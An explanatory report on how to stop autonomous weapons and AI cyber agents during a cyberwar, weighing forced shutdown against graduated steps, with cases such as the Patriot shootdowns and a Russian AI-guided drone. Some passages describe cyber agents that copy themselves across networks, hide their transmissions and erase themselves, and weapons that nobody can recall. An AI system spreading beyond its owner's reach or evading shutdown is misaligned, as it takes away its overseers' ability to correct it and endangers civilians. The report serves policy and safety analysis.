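# Shutting down autonomous weapons in a cyberwar: forced shutdown or graduated response

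## What is being switched off, and what can be done short of switching it off?

An autonomous weapon is a machine or program that can choose a target and attack it without a person approving that particular attack. Software that breaks into computers and wrecks them can work this way, though public debate has mostly concerned drones, missiles and guns. A *weapons-capable system* is any system that can select and carry out armed or destructive cyber actions without a person approving each one. *Cyberwar* means hostile operations between states through computer networks, alone or alongside armed force.

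During a cyberwar, someone may have to stop a weapons-capable system quickly. An intruder may have got into its software, a fault may be sending it after the wrong targets, or the system may belong to the enemy and be working as the enemy wants. There are broadly two ways to stop it. A *hard shutdown* is a forced, immediate and complete stop that does not wait for the system to finish or cooperate. A *graduated response* is a planned series of steps from mild to severe, in which the defender moves to the next step only when the last one fails or the evidence of trouble grows stronger. The dispute is over whether to force a shutdown first and investigate afterwards, or to force one only after milder measures have failed.

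In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard observed that diplomats discussed physical autonomous weapons in one set of expert meetings and cyber operations in another, with almost no participants in common. Yet the two subjects overlap, because the code that makes a drone autonomous is also what an intruder attacks.

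### Three kinds of weapons-capable system

The most familiar autonomous weapons are armed platforms such as drones, unmanned boats, air-defence guns and missile batteries. In Ukraine, for example, Zavadska (2026) reported in June on an interceptor system that automates 95% of the work of bringing down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities (*Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*). The remaining 5% matters for the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, an operator watches the targets move, picks one and orders the strike, and the drone then steers itself, recognises the Shahed and locks on.

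The interceptor narrowly falls short of being a weapons-capable system because a person approves each attack. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct human control. Whether a drone meets the definition can therefore depend on whether its radio link is working at that moment.

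Autonomous cyber agents are programs, often built around a large language model, that carry out operations inside computer networks with little or no supervision. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contractor documents for a mainly offensive US Army Cyber Command programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would find their own way through an adversary's network and "neutralize" targets, which can mean disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a scenario from a presentation to vendors in which someone loads an agent onto a laptop, and the agent finds other devices on the same network and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. The agents erase themselves when the work is done. No public account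 confirms that a working tool exists.

The programme's page specifies a tool that works "with minimal human oversight". But Christopher Eubank, the same command's commanding general, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that a human in the loop safeguards all work by its current agents. Both statements can be true, since the first is a specification and the second describes agents already in use. Eubank also says that the command gives its agents more autonomy as they prove themselves.

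The remaining kind is the general-purpose AI model inside a targeting or planning system. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System merges sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where users identify targets and weigh responses, and the software company Palantir is its main integrator (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). More than 100,000 people use it, according to a Pentagon official in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Its language models come from commercial laboratories and can be replaced. In Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have replaced Anthropic's Claude without harming operations.

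On paper, Maven is also outside the definition, because people make the decisions. But Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day, which used to take 50 people two weeks, now takes one person four hours, or a little over 14 seconds a strike. The figure comes from a supplier with an interest in promoting its product, and planning a strike is different from approving it. But if the figure is even roughly right, a person who approves strikes as fast as they are planned has time to do little more than look at each one, which leaves little difference between a system that advises and one that acts.

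Shutting down each kind of system poses a different problem. A drone in the air has to come down somewhere. A cyber agent may have copies on machines that its owner has never seen. A planning model is the easiest of the three to switch off, at least physically, because it neither flies nor spreads. Without it, staff officers mostly just work more slowly until someone installs another.

### Who can act

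The options also depend on who controls the system. The simplest case is a system that belongs to the side that wants to stop it. Its commander and operators can give it orders and may have a switch, and other people may have one too. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the target of a cyberattack is often defended by a different organisation, since organisations contract out parts of their defence and rely on software makers to repair their products. A weapon also has suppliers, and some of them can stop it.

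Many Ukrainian interceptor drones depend on Starshield, the military-grade version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian officials reported that Starshield had stopped working on terminals moving at 100 miles an hour or faster, the speeds interceptors need against Russia's jet-powered drones. Elon Musk said that he had ordered the restriction and accused Ukraine's forces of breaking the terms of service, but an insider at Ukraine's defence ministry disputed these claims. Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026) relays an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, that the interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% during the restrictions. A drop of three percentage points over ten days is small, and raids differ, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much the link matters.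 The episode is better evidence that a company outside the chain of command could take away part of a weapon's function while the weapon itself was sound.

If the system belongs to *an adversary*, the defender has no authorised switch and has to break in, jam the links or shoot. Governments are best placed to do this. Lohn writes that they have the authority and capacity to enter rivals' networks and disrupt an attack in progress, and that states are the only hackers who can claim a legitimate use of offensive cyber operations. Vignard writes that a state could plant an exploit (software that takes advantage of a flaw) in an enemy's autonomous weapon long beforehand and trigger it later without warning.

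Sometimes *nobody controls* the system, because its owner can no longer command it and no one else can either. For an armed platform this condition tends to end by itself when fuel and ammunition run out, but software has no such limit. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that once an agent has spread copies of itself across many networks, cutting one link or seizing one machine achieves little, and defenders must find every copy. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this sort. The job of removing the copies would fall to the owners of the computers where they run, such as cloud companies, telecoms operators or a water utility, and each could clean only its own machines. Agents built to the ECHOTRIBBLE specification would report home as little as possible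 and hide their transmissions, which would make them harder for the enemy to catch but would also make their owner slow to learn that it had lost control of one.

A system can move from one case to another within minutes. A hijacked drone still legally belongs to the side that bought it, but that side's orders no longer reach it, and in practice it now belongs to the enemy.

### The port

Forty interceptor drones guard an imaginary port, and one program on a server in the harbour command post coordinates them all. The program takes in radar tracks and decides which drone goes after which intruder. During a raid, it sends the drones to attack without asking the duty officer about each target.

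One evening the regional air-defence centre warns of a possible raid. Some of the drones are already on patrol and the rest are on their launchers. Then the server's security software sounds an alarm because someone seems to have got into the coordinating program.

The duty officer can't tell what the alarm means. A technician may have logged in carelessly. A spy may be inside, reading the radar picture without touching anything. An attacker may be about to send the drones against the ships in the harbour. Or an attacker may want a nervous officer to switch off the port's defences a few minutes before a raid. The first case calls for patience and the third for a quick shutdown, but in the fourth a quick shutdown would help the attacker.

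The technology in this story already exists or is being developed. *Operators of 11th Brigade of National Guard of Ukraine* reports that crews flying interceptor drones by remote control destroyed 95% of the Shaheds in one large attack in the Odesa region. *Для Одессы создают уникальную систему против «шахедов»* (Войтова, 2026) describes a Danish company's project for autonomous unmanned boats that would protect the city of Odesa and its port by intercepting attack drones up to 20 kilometres off the coast.

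How much the officer gives up by grounding the drones depends on the port's other defences and on what is attacking it. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that Ukraine's air defence also includes guns, missiles and fighter jets. It gives interception rates of nearly 60% over three months for the jet-powered Geran-4 and, earlier, around 95% for ordinary Shaheds. The defence therefore has much less capacity to spare when the faster Geran-4s are attacking.

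### Six steps, from watching to destroying

The officer has six options between doing nothing and destroying the system. They are ordered from mild to severe to make them easier to analyze, not because an official procedure prescribes that sequence.

*Closer monitoring* leaves the system unchanged. The officer assigns someone to watch the program's commands as it issues them and to compare its radar picture with an independent one. Eubank says that the Army's teams of AI agents check in with human staff every day. Daily checks suit office work on a network, but a drone can cross a harbour in well under a minute, so monitoring at the port has to be continuous.

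*Restriction* leaves the system running with less authority. The drones keep flying and tracking, but they can attack only targets the officer approves, or can't attack at all. The Ukrainian interceptor described above always works under this kind of restriction, since an operator picks the target and orders the strike. A restriction's reliability depends on where it is enforced. If the block on weapons release is a setting inside the compromised program, the intruder can presumably undo it, but a separate physical lock on each drone's weapon would hold.

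*Isolation* cuts the system's network connections while it keeps running. The officer disconnects the server from everything outside the command post. If the intruder was working by remote control, this ends the session, but any instructions already planted in the program remain. The system also loses useful information, such as distant radar data and orders from headquarters.

*An orderly move to a safe state* comes next. The *safe state* is the condition, chosen in advance, in which a stopped system does least harm. The port's drones might fly back to their pads and lock their weapons. A cyber agent might finish the current file operation and then wait, and a planning tool might hand its work back to human staff. Dubber and Lazar give similar advice to operators of power and water systems under attack, who they say should be able to isolate a network, keep running at reduced capacity and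 fall back on local human control. This step is weak because it relies on the system to carry it out. A program under an intruder's control may report that the drones are landing when they aren't.

*Hard shutdown* removes that dependence. The officer cuts power to the server and sends the drones a stop signal that bypasses the coordinating program. Drones in flight then respond differently depending on their design, and some fall.

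*Physical destruction* means shooting down the drones or wrecking the server. It works even when no electronic command gets through. Unlike the other steps, it requires only that someone can find and reach the target.

The table compares the steps for the port's own drones. The times are rough and would vary with the design.

| Step | Speed | Reversibility | What the defender loses | What an intruder can still do |
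|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Starts in seconds, but answers may take much longer | Complete | Staff attention, and time if the threat is real | Everything it could do before |
| Restriction | Seconds, if the lock already exists | Complete | Rate of fire during a raid | Read data, falsify tracks, mislead the person who approves targets |
| Isolation | Seconds to minutes | Good, after checks and reconnection | Outside radar data and distant supervision | Act through code already planted |
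| Move to a safe state | Minutes, as long as the drones take to land | Good, after checks and relaunch | Drone cover until relaunch | Disrupt or fake the procedure |
| Hard shutdown | Seconds | Good for a server, poor for a drone that crashes | All drone cover at once, perhaps some drones | Use the gap, and come back after restart through the same flaw |
| Physical destruction | Seconds to hours, depending on access | None | The system itself | Attack other systems with the same flaw |

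An orderly landing is gentler than a hard shutdown but takes longer, so an officer who tries the milder measures first may order the landing too late for it to finish.

Unlike restriction, isolation can also make a drone more autonomous, because cutting its link removes the human supervisor along with the intruder. Semafor's report on jamming describes some drones that choose their own targets once the link is lost. An officer who wants less autonomous violence from such a drone should lock its weapons before cutting the link.

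Most of the options on the list are unavailable when the system belongs to someone else. A state can't order an enemy's drone to ask permission before firing, for example. The milder steps against an adversary's system are espionage, jamming and intrusion, and the adversary may well interpret any of these as an attack. If nobody controls the agent, each owner of an infected machine can isolate or wipe that machine, but the agent keeps running on others.

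A *circuit breaker* is an automatic stop, set up in advance and designed so that people can reset it quickly. It could impose either a restriction or a full shutdown. The argument for making it automatic is speed. Vignard warns that competing military systems could produce a "flash conflict", much as trading programs, each correctly following its own rules, produce a stock-market "flash crash" before anyone can step in. A breaker that waited for a duty officer would act too late to help. But an automatic breaker is also open to a *false trigger*, which is a shutdown set off by error or by an enemy when the system was sound.

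### Three strands of weaponisation risk

*Weaponisation risk* bundles together three dangers, and a measure that reduces one of them can increase another.

The most obvious danger is that someone turns the system to hostile use. Vignard cites Stuxnet, the malicious program that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site spin until they broke, as proof that a cyber operation can shut down, damage or take control of physical equipment. She also reports that after a 2014 review of US weapon systems, the Pentagon's head of weapons testing judged nearly all the tested systems significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. That finding is old and concerned mostly conventional arms, but Vignard sees no reason to expect autonomous ones to be immune. The danger grows with the number of weapons, because every weapon of a class may have the same flaw. At the port, an intruder who took control of the coordinating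 program could control all 40 drones without hacking each one.

An enemy can also use the off switch as a weapon. It might steal the shutdown command, or set off an alarm that frightens the owner into giving it. The Starshield case shows how this could work, although Musk was not Ukraine's enemy and the limit was partial. One change to a satellite service affected fast interceptors across the whole country without anyone breaking into a drone, and an enemy with the same access could choose when to make such a change.

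The third danger comes from fear of being switched off. *Use-it-or-lose-it pressure* is the incentive to use a weapon early because it may soon be disabled. The same fear can push a state to automate more, so that its weapons keep working when it can no longer command them. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate without human input if an attack killed a state's leaders or cut it off from cyberspace. They think the idea would appeal especially to smaller powers, but they describe only a motive for building such a system and name no state that has built one. The war in Ukraine offers related evidence, though it concerns jamming rather than shutdown. As Russia gets better at cutting the links to Ukrainian drones, there is more reason to build drones that can fight without a link. Semafor also reports that British defence officials are considering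 ending the rule that humans always choose targets, but the official it quotes points to adversaries who won't keep such a rule, which is more a fear of falling behind than of being switched off.

This last danger can arise at the port even if no enemy has broken into the server. A duty officer who believes that headquarters will order the drones shut down in ten minutes has a reason to launch them immediately at whatever is on the radar.

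## What happens to a weapon when it is suddenly switched off?

When someone suddenly cuts power to the port's server, the drones do what their designers decided in advance. Some land, some hover, and some continue any attack they have begun.

Engineers classify machines by what happens when a part fails. A *fail-safe* machine goes into a safe state. On a train, air pressure keeps the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. A *fail-operational* machine keeps working, usually because it has spares. An airliner carries several flight computers because an aircraft that loses all control at cruising height has no safe state. A *fail-deadly* machine attacks when something breaks, as Dubber and Lazar's "cyber dead hand" would after losing contact with a state's leaders.

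The same weapon can respond differently to different failures. A drone that falls when its battery dies may continue its attack when it loses its radio link, so unplugging the transmitter won't necessarily shut it down.

The table gives typical behaviour for five platforms. Designs vary, and the last column is a judgement about ordinary conditions, not an official ranking.

| Platform | Sudden power loss | Loss of link | Orderly stop | Usually safest |
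|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in flight | Falls or glides, with no control over where | Follows stored instructions to hover, return, land or carry on | Flies to a chosen landing place with its weapon locked | Orderly stop, if the drone still responds |
| Loitering munition | Crashes with its warhead, which may or may not explode | Aborts, or keeps searching until its fuel runs out | Breaks off and destroys itself over empty ground, or lands if it can | Orderly stop before the final dive |
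| Air-defence battery under attack | Radar and launchers go dead | Fights on with its own radar and less information | Launchers go to standby once another battery covers the area | Human approval of each shot until cover arrives, if there is time for it |
| Swarm with a shared coordinator | If the coordinator loses power, each drone falls back on its own instructions | Some drones receive the stop order and others don't | Weapons lock, then the drones land in turn | Locking each weapon directly, then landing |
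| Missile already launched | Flies on without guidance | Continues to its last calculated point, or follows its own seeker | Operator sends an abort command | Early abort over empty ground |

### Lost links and flight termination

A drone's autopilot receives regular messages from the ground. If they stop for a set number of seconds, it starts a *lost-link procedure*, a set of instructions that operators stored before take-off. The drone might climb to regain a line of sight to the antenna, circle at an agreed point while it tries to reconnect, and then fly home and land. A small quadcopter may simply hover or return to where it took off. An armed drone should lock its weapon as soon as the procedure starts, because at that point nobody knows why the link failed.

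These procedures work better after a radio fault than in a war. To fly home, a drone needs to know where it is, and the jamming that cut its link may also block satellite navigation. A returning drone can also lead an enemy to its launch site. The software can fail even in peacetime. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back, and it strayed into the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

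A *flight termination system* brings down a drone that neither responds to commands nor follows its stored instructions. It has its own receiver and battery. On command, it bypasses the autopilot and cuts the engine, opens a parachute, forces the aircraft into a spin or fires a small explosive charge. An intruder who controls only the autopilot can't block a termination system that is fully separate from it. The system adds weight and cost, and it gives an enemy one more radio command to steal.

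A drone that is switched off in flight keeps moving forward as it falls. If one of the port's drones is 300 metres up and flying level at 50 metres a second when its motors stop, then, ignoring air resistance, it falls for √(2 × 300 / 9.8) seconds, or about 7.8 seconds, and lands about 390 metres further on. Air resistance would shorten that distance, while wings could lengthen it a great deal. The officer can cut the power immediately if the drone is heading out to sea. If it is crossing the waterfront towards the harbour and isn't about to attack anyone, waiting a few seconds may save people on the quay.

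Without a working termination system, the owner may have to shoot the drone down. The US Air Force did this in September 2009, when operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and a crewed fighter destroyed it before it could leave the country's airspace.

### Weapons that disable themselves

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, lists the Harpy class of loitering munitions among the weapons with autonomous functions that states have fielded for decades. Cutting the power to a loitering munition in flight brings it down with the explosive still inside. It may explode where it lands if the fuze is armed, or otherwise lie there until someone finds it.

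Landmines pose the same problem on a larger scale, and governments addressed it in a 1996 treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol covers *remotely delivered* mines, which artillery, rockets, mortars or aircraft scatter from a distance. The army that scatters them can't send each one a stop signal, so the protocol relies on mechanisms inside the mine. *Self-destruction* means the mine automatically destroys itself. *Self-deactivation* means the mine stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

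The protocol sets numerical limits for self-destruction and self-deactivation in anti-personnel mines. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature as a backup, and the two together must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still working as a mine 120 days after landing. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but only ten may still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, mines that only just meet the 10% limit need a backup that works 99% of the time.

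The protocol prohibits the use of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines that do not meet these standards. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and have no percentages to meet. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines altogether for its members.

This approach is attractive for autonomous weapons because it needs no radio link and no decision under pressure. An enemy can't jam a battery that is running down. But a timer only limits how long the danger lasts. It doesn't protect a person who steps on a mine on the second day, or an aircraft that a weapon misidentifies a minute after launch. Running out of fuel ends a drone's flight but doesn't make its warhead safe, unless the designer has also arranged for the fuze to stop working. The closest equivalent for a cyber agent would be an expiry date in its code, which an intruder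 who can rewrite the agent could remove.

### Stopping a swarm

When the port's server is switched off, it stops assigning targets, and the drones' own instructions determine what they do next. If each drone locks its weapon and lands when it loses contact with the server, unplugging the server is a hard shutdown of the whole swarm. If each drone finishes its last assignment instead, the attacks continue for a while after the server is off. A more sophisticated swarm might pass the server's job to one of the drones so that an enemy could not stop the swarm with a single hit, but then an officer could not stop it by switching off a single machine either.

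Jamming can also split a swarm. If the stop order reaches only 12 of 20 drones in the air, the other eight keep following a plan that relied on all 20, perhaps with no information about where the 12 have gone. Even if every drone receives the order, they can't all land at once. If the pads can take one drone every 15 seconds, landing all 20 takes five minutes.

The officer should therefore first lock each drone's weapon with a direct command that bypasses the server. Once the locks are confirmed, the officer can shut down the server, provided that the drones have their own landing instructions that prevent collisions. Shutting it down earlier risks leaving armed drones in the air with no one directing them, though that may still be better than leaving an intruder in command.

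### A missile already in the air

Most air-defence missiles burn solid fuel, and the motor can't simply be switched off once lit. Cutting a missile's electrical power leaves a fast, heavy object flying without guidance, so stopping it safely requires a command to abort or self-destruct.

According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a missile from Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, flies towards an intercept point that the ground computer calculated before launch. The battery can change the missile's course by radio, and the missile's own radar takes over near the target. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, and some missiles destroy themselves without an order. *Patriot/MEADS CAP*, part of a Pentagon test report, describes a September 2005 test in which the Army fired two PAC-3 missiles, then the newest Patriot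 type, at one target. The first hit the target, and the second automatically self-destructed because it was no longer needed.

Shutting down a missile battery after a launch could make matters worse, because it would cut the radio that operators use to redirect or abort the missile. Operators who want to stop everything should redirect or abort any missiles in flight before they cut the power.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

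During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Between the two shootdowns, commanders restricted the system without turning it off, so the case is directly relevant to the choice between a forced shutdown and a graduated response.

The fullest account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot missile system for over 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for shooting down nuclear missiles, whose designers could accept a much higher risk of error. This mode gave Patriot crews few options between letting an engagement run and halting it.

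When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to handle each step.

In the first shootdown, in the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Americans mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules. He said that a failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers radio queries from friendly forces, had contributed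 to the shootdown. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working.

FlightGlobal also reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of the state of its communications suite. In air defence, this phrase usually means that a battery is fighting apart from the wider command network, not that it fires automatically. The battery could still fire, but it was in effect partly isolated and had less information about which aircraft were friendly.

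After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. This restriction took effect at the launcher, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare to fire, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired. The interceptor's seeker had no ballistic missile to find, but a US Navy F-18 was nearby. The interceptor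 destroyed the plane and killed its pilot.

Hawley's earlier, shorter explanation, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), was that the system misclassified the F-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The two versions differ on what the radar was tracking, and only the later one includes the sequence of orders. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

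In principle, the restricted system was safer than one left fully on. With its launchers ready and automatic mode engaged, the system would presumably have fired at the false track without waiting for an order. Standby gave people one more chance to stop it, and may have prevented other mistaken launches that nobody recorded. But the director didn't realise that making the launchers ready would also authorise them to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers and left the decision to fire for later. However, Hawley considers semi-automatic mode inadequate against ballistic missiles because they arrive so quickly.

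Turning the batteries off would have spared both aircraft, but it would also have stopped the batteries from intercepting missiles. According to Hawley's 2007 report, US Patriot units engaged 11 times during the campaign, hitting ballistic missiles in nine cases and friendly aircraft in two. After the F-18 was hit, the Air Force came close to a full shutdown by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. Hawley says that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because approval would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. The decision did no harm because no more missiles came, but the officers who made it couldn't have known that none would.

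A battery left switched on could be in danger from its own side, too. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) mentions a third incident, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar. A radar crew facing a real anti-radiation missile can sometimes protect itself by switching off the radar, which removes the signal the missile is following. The battery then can't detect other threats, so even then switching off works best when another radar is covering the area.

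The investigations that followed mostly recommended more human control. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had more say in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as evidence that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Hawley's 2007 report supports this, noting that earlier tests had revealed problems with how Patriot classified what it tracked, but that the Army neither fully fixed them nor taught its crews about them.

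But it's hard to add more human control in an emergency. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People who have been watching an automatic system are slow to notice trouble and slow to take over. The port's officer would have this problem if a restriction suddenly required her to approve every target. In a large raid, she might also have more targets than she could handle, which is one of the situations where Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary.

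### Drones that no one can recall

The Patriot operators had an abort command, though they may not have had time to use it, while some newer drones cannot receive such a command at all.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack in August, and later accounts largely rely on its reporting. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relays the newspaper's finding that operators had sent the drone to a specific gas station, where its software selected the final target. The phrase "fully autonomous" in the title of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, therefore needs some qualification. The drone's developers had reportedly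 trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone never reached one. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Ukrainian air-defence officials said that about six drones flew in the group and none emitted radio traffic. Investigators also noted that the drone's remote-control antennas were missing. Both observations suggest that no one was flying it. But as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, the missing antennas don't prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly a pre-programmed route. The onboard computer is better evidence that software chose it. Investigators found unencrypted data on the computer, including pictures of the terrain and code that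 specified which kinds of object to attack.

The reports disagree about where that computer came from. Tom's Hardware says investigators recovered modules from this attack as well as from intact test drones. The Insider refers to the wreckage of other drones, and Rzeczpospolita says the journalists saw two that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If the code came only from those other drones, it shows what the type can do but is weaker evidence about this flight. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars, but it can't confirm what the Russian software did. The rest of the physical evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts.

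Other sightings make the account more plausible. Days before the strike, the Ukrainian news site Glavred quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, on a Molniya that had attacked an important site with only a camera and a computer on board and no control antenna. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that such drones may evade conventional detection systems. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that Kyiv, too, had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

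An autonomous weapon can remain useful after an enemy cuts its communications link, but Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that people then have no way to recall it. Under the Pentagon's AI principles, people should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they can't do this after launch if a drone has no receiver.

A drone's off switch could be a small receiver that only listens for a stop command, which would add no radio signal for the enemy to detect. But the enemy could jam the command, or learn it and use it to stop the drone. Leaving out the receiver avoids both problems, but then the attacker can't call off the strike if, for example, a school bus pulls into the gas station being targeted.

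If a drone has no receiver, people can control it only by setting limits before launch on where it may attack, how long it may search and what kinds of object it may hit. The Molniya seems to have had such limits, since its operators chose the gas station and its software looked for particular objects. But the operators chose a place full of civilians, and limits on what a drone may attack don't stop it from hitting a building on the way.

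People on the ground have to stop such a drone by other means. General Chereshnya, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims that its interceptors brought down some of the new Molniyas in late June, according to Interfax-Ukraine, though the company has an interest in saying so. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and that people there have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that the drones' software won't recognise the tanks.

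## What do law and military policy require?

The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia seems to have had no receiver, so nobody could call it back. No treaty in force contains a general ban on weapons that cannot be recalled. The oldest similar rule is in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which lets a navy lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour of its losing control of them, and forbids it to use torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss. Amended Protocol II sets comparable limits for some landmines. For drones, missile batteries and cyber agents, there are only national and allied policies, a non-binding UN text, and the general law on attacks.

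### Rules that governments set for their own weapons

The Pentagon sets American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. If an autonomous weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must "terminate the engagement" or get more input from an operator before it continues. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The directive also applies the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles to weapons that use AI. One principle calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which means breaking off what a system is doing or switching it off.

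The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and ships against fast or very large attacks. To count as supervised, a weapon must let operators step in and end its attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The port's drones might qualify, but only if the duty officer could stop them in time.

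The directive does not cover autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so its testing and approval rules would not apply to an agent built to the ECHOTRIBBLE specification. The 2020 principle on deactivation would still apply, because it covers all the Pentagon's AI. But the principle is one sentence long and gives no method for switching off a program that has copied itself onto other people's machines.

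In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call the 2023 directive necessary but insufficient and want the Pentagon to review it every two to three years. They want people at every level of command to be able to intervene in, redirect or terminate a system's actions. Their proposed safeguards range from software that predicts errors to a cutoff that ends the mission. They insist that intervention be immediate, but give no rule for when a commander should redirect a system rather than cut it off.

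NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, require "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Neither document is legally binding. Both give deactivation as only one example of an acceptable response, so a commander can follow them either by blocking a faulty drone's weapon or by cutting the drone's power.

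China has come closest to treating the lack of an off switch as a reason to ban a weapon. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. The third is "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The other four are lethality, a complete absence of human control during the task, indiscriminate killing, and the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, which is a common reading, the ban would cover almost nothing. The Molniya can't be recalled, for example, but there is no evidence that it learns new functions in flight. The paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time, a stricter standard that many air-defence missiles might not meet in their last seconds of flight.

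### The UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of that December, provides that states "should" ensure that lethal autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have mechanisms that make them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon can have a timer instead of an off switch. A drone without a receiver could satisfy the clause if its warhead reliably disarmed itself after 20 minutes, even though nobody could stop it before then.

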